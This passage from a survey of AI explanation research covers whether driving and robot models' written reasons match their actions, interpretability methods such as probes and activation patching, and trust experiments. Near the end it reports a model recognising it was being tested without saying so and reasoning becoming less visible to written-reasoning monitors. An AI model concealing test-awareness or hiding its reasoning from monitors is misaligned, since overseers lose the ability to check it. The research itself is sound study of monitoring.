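The paper reports that Pinocchio improved faithfulness by 4 per cent over the planner rewarded for agreeing with the annotations and by 18 per cent over the planner rewarded only for its path. Both figures are differences in percentage points in the last column, which shows how often Gemini found a trace consistent, not how often the trace accurately described how the planner worked.

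The 18-point gain is large, and the path became only slightly less accurate. The 4-point gain is much less certain. It shrank to 2.4 points on American scenes, and the planner rewarded for agreeing with the annotations did better on the two comparisons that involve the camera image. Gemini also supplied the labels from which Pinocchio learned, so part of any gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. Pinocchio's clearest contribution was in matching the path to the justification, which it did 71 per cent of the time in the German scenes, compared with 65 per cent for its closest rival.

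One of the alternative rewards came closer to testing whether the planner's reasoning influenced the path, by comparing that reasoning with reasoning swapped in from elsewhere. It barely changed the share of consistent traces, which was 43.9 per cent, so rewarding this influence does not automatically produce text that people would find consistent.

Another experiment reversed the tree test by using Gemini to add hazards to 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini then judged whether each model's reasons reflected the hazard, whether its path did, and whether the reasons matched the path.

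| Model | Reasons responded | Path responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for an accurate path only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement is 7.6 per cent divided by Alpamayo's 4.6 per cent. These percentages represent about five scenes and three scenes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Foutter and colleagues treat the results as an indication of direction, since none of the models had been trained on AI-generated images.

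The low scores are more informative than the ratio. The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path for the hazard in about 21 scenes, but its reasons accounted for the change in only five. In one scene with a cyclist, the planner rewarded only for its path wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote a plan to yield but steered without braking. A passenger who read either text would have expected the car to slow down.

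### Why a consistent trace can still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues argue that passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They start from an ideal planner in which each step depends only on the one before it:

P(text and path | image) = P(scene | image) × P(justification | scene) × P(manoeuvre | justification) × P(path | manoeuvre)

In such a planner, the image can affect the path only through the words. The path depends only on the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre only on the justification, and so on back to the image. A perfect judge should therefore find every link consistent, and if it doesn't, the planner cannot be working in this ideal way.

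The argument does not work in reverse. Suppose engineers train two separate networks on the same recorded drives. One turns camera images into paths without using language, and the other turns the same images into descriptions, justifications and manoeuvres. Drivers usually go round fallen trees, so the first network plans a lane change. The annotations usually explain lane changes by obstacles, so the second network gives the tree as the reason. All five comparisons come out consistent, even though the network that writes the explanation plays no part in planning the path.

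Even this pair of networks would pass the test of removing the tree, since both receive the edited image. But an engineer could switch off the network that writes the text and the car would drive exactly as before, so the text would be a false account of how the car decided, even though it described the driving well. Alpamayo's parts are connected, so the words can affect its path, but nothing in the design ensures that they do.

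Full faithfulness requires a different kind of evidence, namely that changing the written reason changes the action. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the ideal planner has to turn right, whatever the cameras show. Foutter and colleagues considered such interventions impractical to build directly into the training objective, so they settled for consistency.

Their claim that consistency is necessary is also open to doubt. A car might mistake a long shadow for a fallen tree, write that a tree blocks the lane, and change lanes for that reason. Its trace would fail the comparison with the camera image but would still report truthfully why the car moved. The wheelchair robot that told its user it had not located her cup was useful for the same reason. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that every step follows correctly from the last, so the five checks measure both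 whether the model reasons well and whether it reports its reasoning.

A planner that chose its path from the written label alone would drive badly. "Lane change left" does not specify where a tree's branches end, so the car could clip them. A good driving model has to get such details directly from the images. It is more reasonable to require that the words determine the main decision, while the model uses the images to work out the exact path.

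### Changing the words

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carried out the missing interventions on four finished models. They kept the camera images fixed, edited each model's reasons and measured how far the path moved. The edits included deleting the text, replacing it with meaningless characters of the same length, and reversing the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right".

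Any rewording can slightly change a network's output, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives average movements in metres. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless text | Decision reversed | Cameras blanked |
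|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether there was any text than on what it meant. For ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. This may be partly because ORION's path generator receives an internal summary of its planning rather than the written text.

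Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's written reasons changed the car's path hardly more than paraphrasing them did, so the model can apparently usually determine the path from the images alone. Reversing the reasons changed the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, so they have some influence when they conflict with the images.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are only weakly connected. But blanking the cameras is a severe standard for comparison, because a car that reverses a small nudge should move much less than one that can no longer see the road. An average of 0.64 metres might be most of what such a reversal requires, but it would be far too little if the text had changed from stopping to driving on.

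The researchers also ran the object-removal test on real recordings. For Alpamayo-1.5, they erased 157 objects that the model had named as relevant, along with their shadows, reflections and glare. The model's new reasons consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, but its planned path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right to avoid a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but planned nearly the same path as before. The researchers give examples of this failure but don't report how often it occurred.

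A simpler test, which needed no editing, compared the direction a model wrote that it would go, left or right, with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

This is the most striking result in the study, but the measure may be unfair to Alpamayo. The end of the path shows little about a nudge, because a car that nudges left round a parked van then returns to its lane, and on a bend the path follows the road to one side. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that its statements were mostly about turns or lane changes. A fairer test would compare the path with the centre of the lane at the moment of the nudge.

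In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with ones that called for contradictory behaviour, and its path did not change at all. They tested only one scene, so the smaller but measurable effects that Manalu and colleagues found over hundreds of scenes are better evidence.

The main part of *CausalDriveBench* tests models on 7,285 questions about what matters in a traffic scene. For example, at a junction with a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and a parked van, the car proceeds because of the light. The pedestrian would matter if she stepped out, and the van does not matter. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with accuracy in planning a path. The model with the most accurate paths ranked seventh on the questions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, while a general model closely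 related to the one NVIDIA built it on answered 71 per cent.

Chembu and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which may have lowered the scores of driving models that rarely answer questions. Even so, the result fits the other evidence that how well a car drives and how soundly it explains traffic and its own actions are poor guides to each other.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

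Engineers can also compare a robot's written plan with its actions while it is working. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" and then reaches for the cream cheese. They define an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. This is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of faithfulness, because it covers whether the robot does what it wrote but not why it chose that step.

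Their method runs each time the robot has written its next step:

1. The model generates ten possible sequences of movements for that step. They differ because the model has some randomness in it.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives an image from the start of the task, an image of the predicted result and the written step. It returns a yes or no on whether the result fulfils the step.
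4. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

The approach makes sense because the plans were usually better than the movements. On ten household tasks the model had trained on, such as putting soup and butter in a basket, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. With the check, the robot succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of trials. It still succeeded more than 91 per cent of the time when instructions were reworded or objects were described differently. A new camera angle and background reduced success to 45 per cent, but that was over 17 per cent better than the next-best method.

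The check helped most with new combinations of familiar skills. For example, a robot that had learned to put A and B in a basket, and separately to put C there, might then have to put in A and C. Considering ten sequences instead of one raised success on such tasks by about 15 per cent.

All these experiments ran in simulation, where the robot could test its movements in exact copies of its world. A robot in a real kitchen would have to rely on a learned model of what happens when it pushes a cup, and that model would make mistakes. GPT-4o also misjudged some close contacts between gripper and object. The check cannot produce a better sequence if none of the ten is any good.

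With this method, the written step affects the robot's actions, because the check compares every sequence of movements with that step. The method's inventors do not emphasise this advantage. If someone changed "soup" to "cream cheese", the check would approve different movements. In this respect, a robot with the check is closer to the ideal planner than Alpamayo is, but only for what it is about to do, because the written step gives no reason for choosing the soup.

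The check also enforces bad plans as strictly as good ones. If the old man's robot wrote "pick up the full cup" because it had misunderstood his daughter, the check would make sure it took the full cup. The plan would at least give him an accurate warning, if he could see it in time.

### Robots that state their next step

Google DeepMind has made written steps part of a commercial product. Its technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes two models. A planning model handles conversation with the user, breaks the task into steps and checks whether each one has succeeded. A movement model turns each step into movements, and can write out more detailed reasoning before it acts. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model can look up the weather forecast and send the instruction to pack a rain jacket. The movement model may then write that it will pick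 up the jacket from the wardrobe, followed by "move the gripper to the left".

The published traces mostly describe what the robot will do. One names the next step, picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and lists the arm and wrist movements. A bystander could use this to predict the robot's next move, which may be what matters most to them. The reason for packing a rain jacket is in the planning model's weather information, so a user who wanted to know the reason would have to ask that model.

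The robots made clearly more progress on tasks with several steps when they wrote out these thoughts, which makes the thoughts functional in Foutter and colleagues' terms. DeepMind also presents them as a way to understand the robot. The company's announcement, Parada (2025), *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, says the model "thinks before taking action and shows its process", and its product page promises decisions that are more transparent in natural language. The technical report bases its claim of better interpretability on qualitative evidence, such as engineers being able to read the traces and predict the next step. Nobody edited the thoughts to see whether the robot's movements changed, as Manalu and colleagues did with cars.

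The later versions still separate planning from movement. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the planning model communicates with people, tracks the task's progress and can ask for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement emphasizes this communication and new physical skills, and no longer promises that the robot will show its thinking. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that version 2.5, announced in November 2026, also pairs a model that plans from instructions and camera video with one that generates movements.

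As in Hi Robot, the movement model takes the written instruction as input, so the planning model can accurately give that instruction as the reason the arm went to the wardrobe, but any explanation it gave of the robot's grip on the jacket would be a guess.

### Reasoning without words

Writing out thoughts takes time, and some researchers doubt that language is suited to controlling movement at all. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that a sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" stays the same through many short bursts of movement and contributes little to any one of them. Words also express exact positions and forces poorly. The phrase "lane change left", for example, did not specify the exact path round the branches of a tree.

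Their robot therefore reasons in lists of numbers, which the researchers call continuous thoughts, and never turns them into text. The model produces a small set of these thoughts before it moves and uses them for the whole run of movements that follows. To prevent the thoughts from being usable by only one network, the researchers make a second copy of the model predict the right movements from them. The copy's weights are a running average of the original's, so the two are similar but not identical.

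The results give engineers a strong reason to work this way. On two real robots, average success on parts of tasks was 40.4 and 26.3 per cent higher than with the well-known model π0.5. In simulation, the largest gains came when the researchers moved objects to new places (from 26.8 to 39.3 per cent success) or changed the task (from 24.8 to 37.1 per cent). In those cases, a robot can't succeed by repeating a movement it has memorised.

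Other designs still use some language. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) has a model plan in a few internal steps, and found that six worked better than one or thirty. Its title calls this planning "verbalizable", which means software can turn it into words. Users could then read the plan, but researchers would need to test separately whether the words match it. *XCoT-VLA* uses language only to prepare the training data.

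Continuous thoughts may well be closer to the real causes of a movement than Alpamayo's sentences are. Wu, Matsushima and Ota deliberately removed some shortcuts by which the movements could have bypassed the thoughts, and no such restriction applies to Alpamayo's text. They also call the thoughts verifiable, but the verifier is another copy of the network, and it confirms that the thoughts are useful for acting. The thoughts are numbers, and a person who looked at them would learn nothing. If the old man's robot worked this way, it would need an additional model to put its thoughts into words before it could tell him why it had taken his cup. An engineer who doubted the answer would have to examine the network itself.

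## Reading a robot's goals from inside its neural network

The neural network in the old man's robot processes everything as numbers. Such a network splits its input into small pieces called tokens, each of which might be a word of the instruction or a patch of the camera image. The tokens pass through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These lists are the network's internal activity, and the network uses them to turn "clear the table" into a movement of the arm. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how this happens. Researchers developed most of its tools on language models and have only recently tried them on robots.

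### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe tests whether someone could read a particular fact from the activity. *Progress Probes P²* describes the usual recipe in its 2026 account of robot monitoring. Researchers record the activity while the robot works, label each moment with the fact they care about, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the numbers. Suppose the fact is whether the robot will put a cup on the counter or hand it to the man, and only two numbers in the layer matter, h₁ and h₂. The formula might be

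score = 2h₁ − 3h₂

P(counter) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

If h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.2, the score is 1.2 and the probe gives the counter a probability of 77 per cent. A probe that does well on new recordings shows that the activity contains information about the destination. But the robot may not use that information, and the probe may have learned to detect something else. If the robot went to the counter only in the afternoon, the probe might be detecting the afternoon light.

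Single numbers in a layer rarely mean anything by themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which units 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activity as a sum of features:

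activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed pattern of numbers, and z is how strongly that feature is active. At any moment, almost every z is zero. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model OpenVLA and let about 64 be active at a time.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so people name each one by looking at when it switches on. These names can be wrong. Researchers thought one feature in a language model meant "God", but such a feature might switch on for any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Features are even harder to name in robots, which output movements instead of words. Jin and colleagues therefore picked out moments when the robot arm's path changed, grouped similar ones, and looked for features that switched on or off at those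 moments, such as when the gripper opened.

In an intervention, researchers change the network's activity while it is running to see whether the robot's action changes too. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes one kind, steering, which holds a feature at a high value. Researchers can also switch a feature off, or use patching, which copies in activity from another run.

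Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations because they can rule out a common cause. Suppose the old man's robot moves slowly whenever a "full cup" feature is on. The feature may be slowing the arm, or the robot may slow down near people, who often have full cups. If the engineer switches the feature on in an empty room and the arm slows, the man's presence can't be the reason. She should also try a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance might slow the arm.

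### Strengthening "slow" and "up"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, made what they describe as the first attempt to use these methods on large robot models. Sparse autoencoders need a lot of training data, which is scarce in robotics, so they examined individual units instead. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum:

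output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Each w is a value vector, a list of numbers that stays the same once training ends. The weights f depend on what the robot sees and what someone has told it to do. The researchers used the sum as follows:

1. They put each value vector through the network's last step, which turns a list of numbers into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. This shows which words the vector favours. One vector in OpenVLA favours "up", "coming" and "forth".
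2. They grouped vectors that favour related words into clusters such as "up" or "slow", either by hand or with software.
3. While the robot was working, they replaced the weight of every vector in a cluster with a fixed number, such as 10.
4. They measured how the movement changed.

If a "slow" vector normally has a weight of 0.5, raising that weight to 10 adds 9.5 times the vector to the layer's output, which later layers then use. The arm slows down only if the network has connected the word "slow" with slow movement.

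It is surprising that the words are there, because although these models descend from language models, their robot training rewards only movement codes, which take the place of rarely used words. Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of π0 and of the image-and-language model it came from, and found recognisable patterns about equally often in both. One vector in π0 favours "tough" and "strength", and another favours the names Javier, Jorge and Alberto. Names seem unlikely to help a robot move objects, so a readable pattern may be left over from earlier training.

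The researchers first steered OpenVLA through ten simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each task per setting. The gripper moved 28 per cent further on average with a "fast" cluster strengthened than with a "slow" one. All ten comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect size ranged from large to slightly negative, so "fast" had practically no advantage in at least one setting. Because the average compares fast with slow rather than with the unaltered robot, it doesn't show which cluster had the larger effect. The "up" cluster had about twelve times as much effect in the second half of the layers as in the first, though results varied widely between runs.

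The researchers then tested a related model, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 arm. They trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, with the arm carrying it at a low, medium or high height, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions for these demonstrations never mentioned height or speed. In the tests, the researchers strengthened six vectors at a time and recorded ten runs for each condition.

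Strengthening the "low" vectors made the robot carry objects lowest, and strengthening the "slow" vectors made it move slowest. Strengthening "high" and "fast" changed little, perhaps because the robot's normal movement was already high and fast. Six random vectors had hardly any effect, which is good evidence that the meaning of the chosen vectors mattered. Adding the word to the instruction also had less effect than strengthening the vectors, but this comparison is weaker because the resulting instruction, "low place penguin in basket", was unnatural.

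Another limit of the speed test is that the arm always carried out the unaltered movement, to keep the conditions comparable, while the software calculated what the steered network would have done. The "slow" cluster also combined three vectors about slowness with three about safety, so the test can't show whether the slowness or the safety vectors slowed the predicted movement. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

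These experiments show that some words inside the network can affect how the arm moves. But "low" and "slow" don't describe the robot's goal, which was to put the penguin in the basket however high the arm moved.

### Finding the task itself

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, looked for the robot's goal inside the model OpenVLA. They used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the goal, such as putting the bowl on the stove, depended only on the instruction. They trained a probe to predict which of the ten tasks OpenVLA would carry out.

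They also gave the robot prohibitions, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. In 92 matched pairs of runs, it did the task 81 times when told to and 76 times when told not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The probe's output was much the same for both instructions.

A second probe showed that the word "not" had reached the network. It could tell "not" apart from a neutral word such as "please" perfectly at layer 4 and with 76 per cent accuracy at layer 28. Yet "not" had no detectable effect on which task the robot did. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) takes its title from this kind of gap between what a network encodes and what controls its behaviour. OpenVLA's failure is less surprising because its final training used only ten instructions, none containing a prohibition. Another model,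 π0.5, did no better in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), completing the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to do it.

Srivastava and Aqlan then used patching to find where the network represents the goal. They ran the network on the same camera image with two different instructions and copied activity from one run into the other. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch to the other task's first movement code). Copying the activity of the instruction words that differed scored 0.94 at layer 8 but only 0.18 from layer 16 onwards. Copying the activity of the last token before the movement scored 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onwards. The information that selects the task therefore moves from the instruction words to that last token.

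Next they tried to make the robot do a different task from the one in its instruction.

| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the robot did the other task |
|---|---|
| The instruction words, by a fixed amount, at layer 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed changes, or a copy made once before the movement, at layers 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Every part of the movement, by copying, at layer 16 | 7 of 18 |
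| Every part of the movement, by copying, at layer 24 | 15 of 18 |

The failures in the second row occurred because OpenVLA writes each movement as several codes, one after another. A single copy just before the movement changed the first code, but the later ones could still draw on the original instruction. A probe at layer 16 might read the goal easily, but an engineer who edited only that spot would fail to redirect the robot.

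The 12 redirected runs are the best evidence here that researchers have found a goal inside a robot's network, because the edit changed which task the robot completed, not just its speed. The runs all used one model in one simulated scene, with only three pairs of tasks.

The probe was less useful as a warning system. It flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did the forbidden task, but also all 25 in which it stalled, so it did no better than a program that searches the instruction for "not". It did better when the researchers changed the instruction partway through. Given one run in which the robot ignored the change and one in which it obeyed, the probe ranked them correctly 88 per cent of the time, but a probe that used only the camera image and the instruction, with no access to the network, did so 87 per cent of the time.

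### Copying one task into another

Grant and colleagues ran far more tests, with over 420,000 runs on five vision-language-action models and one model without language. They recorded a model's activity during one task, then copied that activity into the same model during a run with a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, while SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 did so just over half the time.

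The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. Activity copied from stacking blocks made the arm stack blocks in all 26 runs where the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 runs. The arm never did the wrong task in 49 runs without copying, and did so once in 48 runs with a random change of the same size. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs and closed its gripper on another block or on nothing.

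Grant and colleagues conclude that the models have learned movements tied to fixed positions rather than an idea of the task. The copying test only weakly supports this. In π0.5, they replaced the activity in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movement, where the movement has almost been computed. This is close to playing back recorded commands, which would also miss an object that had been moved. Without copying, the arm went to the object's new position.

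In another experiment, which is more informative about goals, they removed the instruction and edited the activity where its words would have been, in the part of the network that processes images and language. In four of the five models, this made the robot choose the right task, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. This agrees with Srivastava and Aqlan's finding that the goal is easiest to change at the instruction words.

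How much an instruction matters also depends on the scene. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 96 per cent of runs when the objects on view made the task fairly obvious, but in only 12 per cent when all ten tasks shared a scene. A probe could identify the kind of instruction a model had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, more than 99 per cent of the time. When the scene makes the task this obvious, an engineer could therefore read the user's request from the network and wrongly conclude that the robot was acting on it.

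*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) proposes a way to separate which object a robot has selected from where it is reaching. Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup on its left, with a bowl on its right. Researchers copy activity into its neural network, first from a run that asked for the bowl, then from a run that asked for the cup after the two objects had swapped places. If the copied activity represents the chosen object, it should redirect the arm only in the first case; if it represents the layout, it should do so only in the second.

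### What a list of features leaves out

An engineer could try to explain a robot's action by listing the features that were active at the time. Jin and colleagues tested how much information such a list preserves by replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activity, but the robot's success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. With π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95 per cent at every layer they tested.

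The difference probably comes from how the two models produce movements. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. These errors build up, and the robot usually stops moving. An explanation based on that autoencoder would have left out something the robot needed, even though it was almost complete by the usual measure.

A single feature is also unlikely to represent a robot's goal. Grant and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and found no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept-task combinations they tried. They suggest that the networks store a concept across several features, so losing one makes little difference.

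### From a readable goal to a purpose

Suppose the engineer finds activity in the old man's robot that represents "remove the cup", and changing that activity makes the arm reach for a plate instead. She has found a goal the robot acts on. But this goal, like the penalty for spills, doesn't show whether someone wanted to prevent scalds or just keep the room tidy.

The daughter could add her reason to the instruction, and a probe might then find "scald" in the network. This alone would be weak evidence that the robot was acting on her reason, since a probe could also find "not" in OpenVLA while the robot did what it had been told not to do. After the robot had passed the test with hot soup and cold water, the engineer could weaken the network activity that represents burns and repeat the test. If the robot then left the soup but still cleared empty cups when told to, the danger of burns had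 probably been guiding its choice. This would be much better evidence than a sentence about scalds, though Jonas would still say that the purpose belonged to the daughter.

Probes can also detect only what someone has labeled. Srivastava and Aqlan's probe was limited to ten tasks. If engineers had trained a probe on the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp, using labels from people who watched the videos, the probe would have learned to classify hovering in front of the object as grasping.

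### Turning activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need a list of labels. It starts with two copies of a language model. One learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important tends to score badly.

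This training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without writing so. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

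Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. A full account of a network has proved hard to produce, and the team now favours research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

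This is partly because written reasoning may be becoming less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Turning a network's internal activity into text looks more promising, and Anthropic already uses it for some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

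Anthropic developed this method for language models. A translator for the old man's robot would also have to put positions and forces into words, but it could still save the engineer time. If it described the network's activity before the robot took a cup as "hot drink near the edge", she would know which feature to weaken first. After weakening it, she could tell from the arm's next movement whether the description was right.

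## Bottle-opening and evacuation robots: what explanations do to trust

The old man can't check an explanation by weakening part of his robot's network, so he has to decide from what he sees and hears whether to let the robot carry his tea. Engineers often hope that explanations will make people trust robots more, but extra trust helps him only if the robot is trustworthy. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how explanations affect people's trust in a robot, their ability to predict it and their willingness to follow it, which do not always change together.

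### Learning to open a medicine bottle

In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues taught a Baxter robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. They chose this task partly because what matters most is how hard the hand presses, which video doesn't show. People wearing a glove with 26 force sensors opened three kinds of bottle, 64 times in all. One kind had no lock, one had a cap that had to be pushed before twisting, and one had a lid that had to be pinched at particular points.

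The robot's software learned two things from these demonstrations:

- The symbolic planner learned a grammar of actions. A grammar of English allows some orders of words and excludes others, and this one does the same for actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull. Where there is a choice, it gives each option a probability.
- The touch-based model learned to predict the next action from forces. A gripper with two or three fingers feels different forces from a human hand, so a neural network first translates the gripper's readings into their human equivalent. The model then predicts what a demonstrator would have done next.

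Another program combines the grammar and the touch-based model by searching for the sequence of actions that is most probable when both are taken into account. Suppose the robot has grasped a cap, and the grammar gives pushing a probability of 60 per cent and pinching 40 per cent. The touch-based model, using the forces on the gripper, gives pushing 20 per cent and pinching 60 per cent. Multiplying the figures gives 0.12 for pushing and 0.24 for pinching, so the robot pinches.

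Edmonds and colleagues had the robot try five bottles, two of them new to it, 31 times each. Software combining the planner and the touch-based model succeeded significantly more often than either component alone. The two components were about equally good overall, but the planner did slightly better on the bottle without a lock, and the touch-based model did better on the pinch lock, which was the hardest. On the new bottles, where the forces were unfamiliar, the touch-based model did much worse, while the planner did about as well as before.

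### What viewers trusted and what they could predict

The researchers then showed videos of the robot to 150 people in five groups. Everyone saw it open a bottle once and fail once. One group saw only the videos. Another also saw the planner's steps appear on screen as the robot took them, and a third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. A fourth group saw both displays. At the end of each video, the last group read a summary of the robot's key actions, such as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

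Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from a list of eight, so random guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time. The paper's supplement gives the average scores.

| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
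| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Steps only | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces only | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Seeing the steps raised trust by about ten points, with or without the forces, and improved predictions by 16 percentage points. These differences were statistically significant. Seeing the forces alone made no significant difference to either score.

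Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the explanations people trust most need not come from the components that contribute most to performance. Their evidence is narrower than that suggests, because the combined software opened the most bottles and the combined display earned the most trust. Touch is where performance and trust differed. It was the more useful component on the pinch lock, the hardest one, but adding it to the display of steps raised trust by less than a point, so a manufacturer interested only in trust could leave it out of the display.

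The written summary improved predictions by 11 points, a significant gain, but did not raise trust. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust, on the assumption that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. Their results make this doubtful, and someone who confidently predicts that a robot will drop a cup has no more reason to trust it. Prediction is a better measure of understanding, but a limited one, because a viewer who noticed that a push comes before each twist would score well without knowing that the push releases the lock.

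The experiment also can't show which group's trust best matched the robot's reliability, because every group watched the same robot succeed once and fail once. To find out whether the displays helped people judge the robot, the researchers would have needed to add a second robot that failed more often and check whether people who saw the explanations trusted it less than the first.

### Following a robot that had failed

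People may also trust a robot that explains nothing. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just guided them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the research was about. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

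While the volunteers sat in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left the way they came in, through a doorway marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it. In follow-up tests with other participants and different failures, people began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some still obeyed when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

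Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought that people overestimate what robots know about the world. The team also suggested that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure. But the volunteers may have had better reasons to follow it. They could have assumed that a university would not put them in danger, and a robot made for emergencies might well be guiding them to an exit they had not noticed. Georgia Tech points out that people in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. The experiment shows that a recent failure made no difference to whether people followed the robot, but not that following it was foolish.

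The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Nobody can build a robot that always works, so the warning matters more. But some volunteers who had been told by a person that the robot was broken still followed it once it seemed to be working again. A warning probably has to come when people are deciding what to do, and apply to the current task.

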